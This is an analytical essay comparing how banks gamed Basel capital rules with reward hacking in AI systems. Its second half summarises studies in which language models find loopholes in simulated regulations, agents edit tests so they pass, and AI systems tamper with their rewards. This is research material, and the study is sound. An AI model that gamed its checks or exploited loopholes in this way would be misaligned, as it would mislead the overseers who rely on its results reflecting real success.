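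Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued against regulation by model while Basel II was still a proposal. He offered a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." This can happen without anyone cheating, because a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts by affecting what traders do. Traders buy and sell for different reasons in calm markets, but when prices swing, similar models lead them all to cut the same risks, and their sales push prices down further. Daníelsson thought this had happened in the Russian crisis of 1998, when volatility in some markets jumped from 16 to 40 and many firms breached their risk limits at once.

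Daníelsson's corollary is too sweeping to be a law. His other main example, the stock market crash of 1987, involved a popular trading strategy in which regulation played no direct part, so a widely used model can fail without regulators' involvement. He also wrote mostly about market prices, and a bank's estimate that a particular firm will default does not normally set off a wave of selling.

Default estimates have a different weakness, which is that the bank gains when they are low. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) measured the effect in Germany, where supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time. So for some years, one bank's estimate for a firm affected that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same firm did not. Both banks were estimating how likely the firm was to default within a year. The estimates that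 counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by roughly an eighth to a sixth. If actual default rates had been used instead of the estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

The 76% includes honest forecasting errors, so the comparison within the same firm is better evidence on incentives. Other results fit the same explanation. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risk, and interest rates were higher on loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests that lenders knew these loans were risky. But banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the understatement was greatest for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues therefore think the new incentives made the models worse, and compare this to Goodhart's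 law. They do not show that anyone deliberately entered false numbers.

### Cruder limits

Basel III, the reforms that followed the crisis, kept the models but limited how much capital they could save. Its leverage ratio requires tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, including many off-balance-sheet commitments. The calculation doesn't use estimates of default risk, so a bank cannot lower this requirement by understating them.

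The leverage ratio treats safe and risky assets alike. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and its models put risk-weighted assets at $20 million. Leaving extra buffers aside, Basel III's 6% minimum for tier 1 capital requires $1.2 million, but the leverage ratio requires $3 million. The bank could replace safe assets with riskier ones until its risk-weighted assets reached $50 million without needing any more capital. The 1988 risk weights were meant to prevent this. The ratio also depends on what counts as an exposure, and banks had already got around an American version of it before the crisis through the sale of expected losses.

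The output floor, agreed in 2017, limits the models more directly. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If the standard weights give $100 million and the bank's models give $50 million, the bank must use $72.5 million. The floor caps the gain from understating risk. It also penalizes a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate, which again gives the bank a reason to sell its best loans. Because the floor applies to the total, a bank whose modelled total is above it can still hold less capital by underestimating the risk of particular loans.

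The United States has not yet settled its version of these reforms. In March 2026 the three federal bank regulators issued joint proposals replacing a disputed 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). EconoTimes reported on December 1, 2026, in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules.

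### Accounting discretion and synthetic risk transfers

Better risk weights would not stop a bank from using the choices that accounting rules allow. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Designing Bank Regulation with Accounting Discretion* (2025), some American banks classified securities before the banking trouble of March 2023 so that falling market prices did not appear in their accounts. In Jones's terms, this was a cosmetic adjustment, not arbitrage. Conduits also depended on accounting choices.

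*The Theory of Financial Stability Meets Reality* (Boyarchenko, Hachem and Kleymenova, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, models a bank that can pay to raise its reported capital ratio from the true value *k* to *k* + *ξ*. The regulator requires the reported ratio to be at least *α*. The bank inflates its ratio until a further increase would cost as much as it saves. When the regulator raises *α*, the bank inflates more, but the inflation grows by less than *α* does, so the true ratio still rises. For instance, if the minimum rises from 8% to 10%, the inflation might grow from 1 percentage point to 1.5, and the true ratio would rise from 7% to 8.5%.

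A stricter minimum therefore works in the model, although evasion wastes skilled labour and the best rule leaves banks with less true capital than the regulator would ideally want. Reducing accounting discretion would make evasion harder, but managers also use that discretion to tell investors what they know about the business, so a regulator would not want to remove all of it.

In a synthetic risk transfer, now a common way to reduce capital requirements, a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to cover the first losses on them. Suppose investors put up $10 million in cash to cover the first $10 million of losses on $100 million of company loans. With a risk weight of 20% on the other $90 million, an 8% capital requirement falls from $8 million to $1.44 million. The bank has also transferred the risk of the first losses, which banks in the 1990s usually kept. Its economic risk falls along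 with its capital requirement, so this is not arbitrage in Jones's sense.

It comes closer to arbitrage if the risk returns to the banking system. The International Monetary Fund warned in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that some banks appeared to be lending to the funds that provided such protection to other banks. If a fund pays for its $10 million stake with $8 million borrowed from a second bank, heavy losses on the loans could leave the fund unable to repay. Part of the risk would then remain in the banking system, with less capital to cover it.

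## Where the comparison with reward hacking holds and where it fails

Few writers have explicitly compared capital arbitrage with reward hacking, and those who have did so in passing. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison in one sentence, treating reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law and citing Jones's paper as an example of the same law in human institutions. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on giving AI systems the right goals, uses the example of a hypothetical rule requiring banks to hold 3% "capital reserves". Accountants then adjust balance sheets to maximize the legal figure, which becomes a much poorer guide to a bank's stability.

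Other writers have each made only part of the comparison. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, expected AI systems to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules, as they already did in simulated games. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens reward hacking to corporations acting immorally but legally. Kay, in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, applies Goodhart's law to risk weights, which led banks to create instruments that changed an asset's category but not its economic character. These remarks are too few to form a literature, so the comparison has to be judged on the argument for it.

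### The argument

The argument has three premises: the rule-maker can act only on a proxy for its true goal, the proxy is easier to improve than the goal, and the agent gains when the proxy improves. If all three hold, the agent will tend to find ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal.

Neither bank supervisors nor AI developers can measure directly whether their goal has been met. A supervisor cannot observe whether a bank would survive the next recession, and a developer cannot test a model's sorting program on every possible list.

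An imperfect proxy causes trouble when there is an easy way to raise it that bypasses the goal. Arbital credits Garrabrant with an example in which imperfection alone does no harm. If proxy and goal are normally distributed and positively correlated, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. Jones's bank could have increased its total capital ratio from 12.0% to 15.0% by raising $6 from shareholders, but remote origination achieved the same increase with some legal work. In programming, storing the answers to five tests takes no more skill for a hard problem than for an easy one, so the shortcut saves the most effort when an honest solution is hardest to find.

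The third premise fits banks better than AI systems, because a bank gains money, whereas a trained model need not want its reward. Training just makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Maier, Maier and David (2025) add in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no real model fully satisfies its training objective, because limited data, model size and computing power each leave some error. For AI, the premise should therefore be that behaviour which improves the proxy becomes more common, which is enough for the argument to hold.

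Optimizing a flawed reward tends to lead to hacking, but doesn't always. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite experiments in which researchers built flawed rewards for nine settings, and optimizing them led to hacking in five. They also write that the true reward typically rises with the proxy at first, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Bank capital may have followed a similar course, since part of the rise in capital ratios after 1988 was real, but nobody measured bank safety well enough to find a turning point.

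### Formal definitions

Capital arbitrage is a kind of reward hacking under a loose definition, such as the one in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which counts any effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers have to rewrite, from environments with too few constraints, where they have to close a gap. The Basel rules had both faults. The flat 100% risk weight on company loans was a flawed reward, and the lower capital charge for guaranteeing loans that the bank had never owned was a gap.

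Skalse and colleagues' definition is stricter. A policy, written π, is a way of behaving, and *J*(π) is the reward that it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if the agent can choose between two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would gain more from the other two. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen.

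Arbitrage that raises the capital ratio but leaves the bank's risk unchanged does not meet this definition of reward hacking, because the proxy rises while the true reward stays the same. Using the freed capital to take more risk can meet the definition.

In the $42 example, the bank cut its capital requirement from $3.36 to $2.00 by selling the loans and keeping a $2 first-loss piece. If it then makes $8.50 of new loans of the same quality, it needs $2.68 of capital, still less than the original $3.36, but its expected loss rises from $0.42 to about $0.50.

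This meets the definition if judged by expected loss. But regulators care most about whether a bank survives a bad year, and the bank is now better able to do so because investors bear the pool's losses above $2. The last column of the table gives the loss rate that would use up the whole bank's capital and reserves if every loan lost the same share of its value. The last row adds a bank that uses remote origination and then makes $36 of new loans.

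| What the bank does | Capital required | Total capital ratio | Expected loss | Loss rate that exhausts capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the $42 of loans | $3.36 | 12.0% | $0.42 | 12.0% |
| Sells them, keeps a $2 first-loss piece and lends $8.50 more | $2.68 | 13.2% | $0.50 | 13.2% |
| Has the entity make them, provides a $2 first-loss piece and lends $36 more | $3.04 | 12.2% | $0.78 | 11.3% |

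With remote origination, the bank reports a higher capital ratio than at the start and would fail sooner, so it meets the definition on either measure. The bank that sold its loans also meets the definition if it chooses to rescue its investors, as many card banks did. If it covered all of the pool's losses, a loss rate of 11.5% would exhaust its capital, even though it reported a ratio of 13.2%.

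However, meeting the definition does little to distinguish the 1988 ratio, because almost every useful measure is hackable in principle. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward never varies. The 1988 ratio was hackable even without securitization, since a bank could raise both its ratio and its risk by replacing a loan to a top-rated manufacturer with a loan to a weak OECD bank.

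*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a baseline policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline does. In the paper's traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps to a highway. This speeds up the traffic already on the highway, but the overall result is worse than with ordinary human driving. Whether a bank's behaviour counts as hacking therefore depends on the baseline chosen. The bank in the last row of the table is less safe than it was before the deal, but it may still be safer than it would have been with no capital rule.

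### A minimum to meet

Training pushes a model towards higher reward, whereas a bank pursues profit and needs only enough capital to satisfy the rule. This difference doesn't remove the problem. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator also sets a threshold, and the threshold alone creates pressure on the proxy.

Banks only need to keep their capital ratios above a threshold and have no reason to push them to extreme values. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart failure, the extremal type therefore matters less here than the adversarial one. A threshold also puts the most pressure on the banks closest to it, which fits the finding by Acharya and colleagues that banks with less equity made more use of conduits.

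Many AI rewards have thresholds, as capital requirements do. A program that passes every test earns no extra reward for being better. A bank with spare capital can expand its lending until the minimum binds again, so the pressure to game the requirement tends to return.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats profit as the corporation's reward, which describes banks more accurately than the claim that they maximize their capital ratios. The intended behaviour is to maximize profit within the law, and fines are supposed to make breaking the law unprofitable. In this version, the capital rule is an imperfect penalty in the bank's reward, and arbitrage is a way to earn the profit while avoiding the penalty.

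### Knowing what the rule is for

Bankers knew why capital rules existed, but Schneier thought an AI would have no conception of a rule's intent. His example was Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. He wrote that a human engineer would know this was cheating but an AI would not.

That is no longer true of language models in general. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked a model to hack various rule systems, it often refused, so it could recognize an improper request. When they showed it loopholes it had found during training, it flagged 37% of them as exploitative. It detected exploitation well when a strategy had obvious legal or ethical overtones, but badly when the loophole lay in an ambiguous procedure. A model may therefore recognize the purpose of a rule in some cases and miss it in others, and recognizing a loophole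 when asked does not prove that the model took the purpose into account when it wrote the strategy.

One of its strategies recommended "hidden city" booking, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts away from such bookings. The scoring let the airline suspend accounts and confiscate miles, so training could have produced these precautions without any understanding of the airline's reasons, even though they look like the work of someone who knows that the airline objects.

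None of the three premises involves knowledge, so the argument holds either way, but knowledge does matter for choosing a remedy. A regulator can tell a bank to respect the purpose of a rule and punish it for ignoring that purpose, as US regulators did with NextBank. The same approach can work with a model only if the model can identify the purpose and gives it enough weight. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) warns that an AI told to make profits and respect both the letter and the spirit of the law may rank these goals in an undesirable order.

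*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit a reward in training from models that exploit a flaw in a task after release. Banks' behaviour is closer to the second kind, because their lawyers found remote origination by reading the rule and noticing the gap, rather than through thousands of rewarded trials.

### Exemptions and badly set requirements

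Behavior counts as reward hacking only if the designers of the reward didn't intend it, but regulators knowingly permitted some of what banks did. In 2004 they chose to set the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal rate. They misjudged these guarantees, but they had seen conduits operate for years and could have required full capital. The growth of conduits after 2004 is therefore a weaker example of reward hacking than remote origination in the 1990s, and owes more to a bad decision by regulators.

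AI developers may also keep a reward they know is flawed because a better one would cost too much. But they do not normally negotiate the reward with the model, whereas banks take part in the debate over their own rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares a corporation that tries to influence the legal process with reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the process that produces its reward. A bank's lobbying for an exemption is closer to reward tampering than to ordinary reward hacking.

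Some arbitrage also corrected requirements that were too high. Econlib (2008) quotes a study that simulated the right capital charges for one class of loans and found them generally below the regulatory standard. The study suggested that this might help explain why banks securitized so many of these loans. If a bank securitizes such a loan and ends up with a requirement that matches its risk, it has not undermined the regulator's true goal.

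Similarly, an AI agent might edit a faulty test that marks a correct program as wrong. A detector for edited test files would report a hack, although the designer might have wanted the edit. Classifying either the edit or the loan sale requires knowing what the rule-maker wanted.

### An experiment with simulated rules

Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model for reward can lead it to find regulatory loopholes. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 have loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds. The paper names only some of the historical regulations, including rules on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, and none of those it names concerns bank capital.

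The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model translates the plan into actions, simulates their effects and calculates a score, which becomes the reward. The instructions do not mention loopholes. When a plan succeeds by exploiting one, the system writes a fix, adds it to the rules and gives no reward to later plans that break it. The main runs had ten rounds of six plans each.

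On the historical rules, the model's plans matched 61.25% of the real repairs, meaning that at least one plan exploited the loophole that each of those repairs had closed. Of the loophole strategies it found, 90.85% matched a real repair. Four other models trained in the same way matched 46% to 52% of the repairs. Making the scoring penalties 20 times larger delayed the model's first loophole but hardly changed how many it found.

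Training contributed less than these figures suggest. The same model without training, given the same 60 attempts, matched 53.75% of the repairs.

| Rule systems | Repairs matched with training | Repairs matched without training |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 61.25% | 53.75% |
| Planted loopholes | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| Planted loopholes in invented worlds | 52.10% | 60.60% |

The model may have read about the historical loopholes, which were public, but memory cannot explain the results in the invented worlds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models can find loopholes when asked only for a high score. It is weaker evidence that reward training makes them do so, because training helped on two sets and hurt on the third.

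Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. A language model decided whether a plan matched a repair, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 pairs. The list of real repairs is incomplete because it covers only loopholes that regulators had noticed. The simulation also leaves out most of what a real institution does when someone exploits its rules.

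### Repairing the rules

When training was extended to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, new loopholes kept appearing after each repair, and the drug patent rules ended with 64 loopholes and 58 added constraints. Many later plans reused an earlier mechanism, reworded to comply with the latest repair. The repairs had some effect, because no plan passed in the final round in four of the five systems.

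Basel's history has a similar pattern. The 2001 rule on recourse left liquidity guarantees without a capital charge until 2004. In both cases, the repair addressed one form of the transaction, but the reason for using it remained. Basel's repairs took years of negotiation, however, while a simulated repair takes a single training round. Regulators also replaced the measure itself in Basel II, which SocioHack does not test. The German evidence on banks' default estimates suggests that a new measure can be gamed in new ways.

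A rule-maker could instead allow for gaming in advance. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) proposes a method. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates how people would falsify their data if that formula were in force, and applies those falsifications to honest past data. The best formula is the one that predicts most accurately from the altered data.

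Suppose data from honest borrowers show that a credit score should rise by 0.75 points for every $1,000 of savings. Lying takes effort, so borrowers lie less when savings count for less. They overstate their savings by 75% if the formula gives savings a weight of 0.75, and by 50% if the weight is 0.5. With a weight of 0.75, every score is too high. With a weight of 0.5, a borrower who has $1,000 reports $1,500 and gets 0.75 points, which is correct. Borrowers still put effort into lying, although their scores are no higher than they should be.

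Hennessy and Goodhart do not apply the method to bank capital, but the German banks can illustrate it. The banks' estimates of default risk were about a quarter too low where they affected capital. Raising every estimate by a third would correct this, but only if the banks did not respond by understating the risk further. The method requires the regulator to know how much understating risk costs the bank. Hennessy and Goodhart prove their results only for simple linear formulas, and for some cost functions the corrected formula may not exist.

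A harder problem is that the method corrects false values of quantities already in the formula, while banks in the 1990s mostly reported true values and changed the legal form of the loan, which the formula did not measure. A regulator would first have to think of that possibility. Liu and colleagues suggest using trained models to search draft rules for loopholes before they take effect, with human experts checking what the models find.
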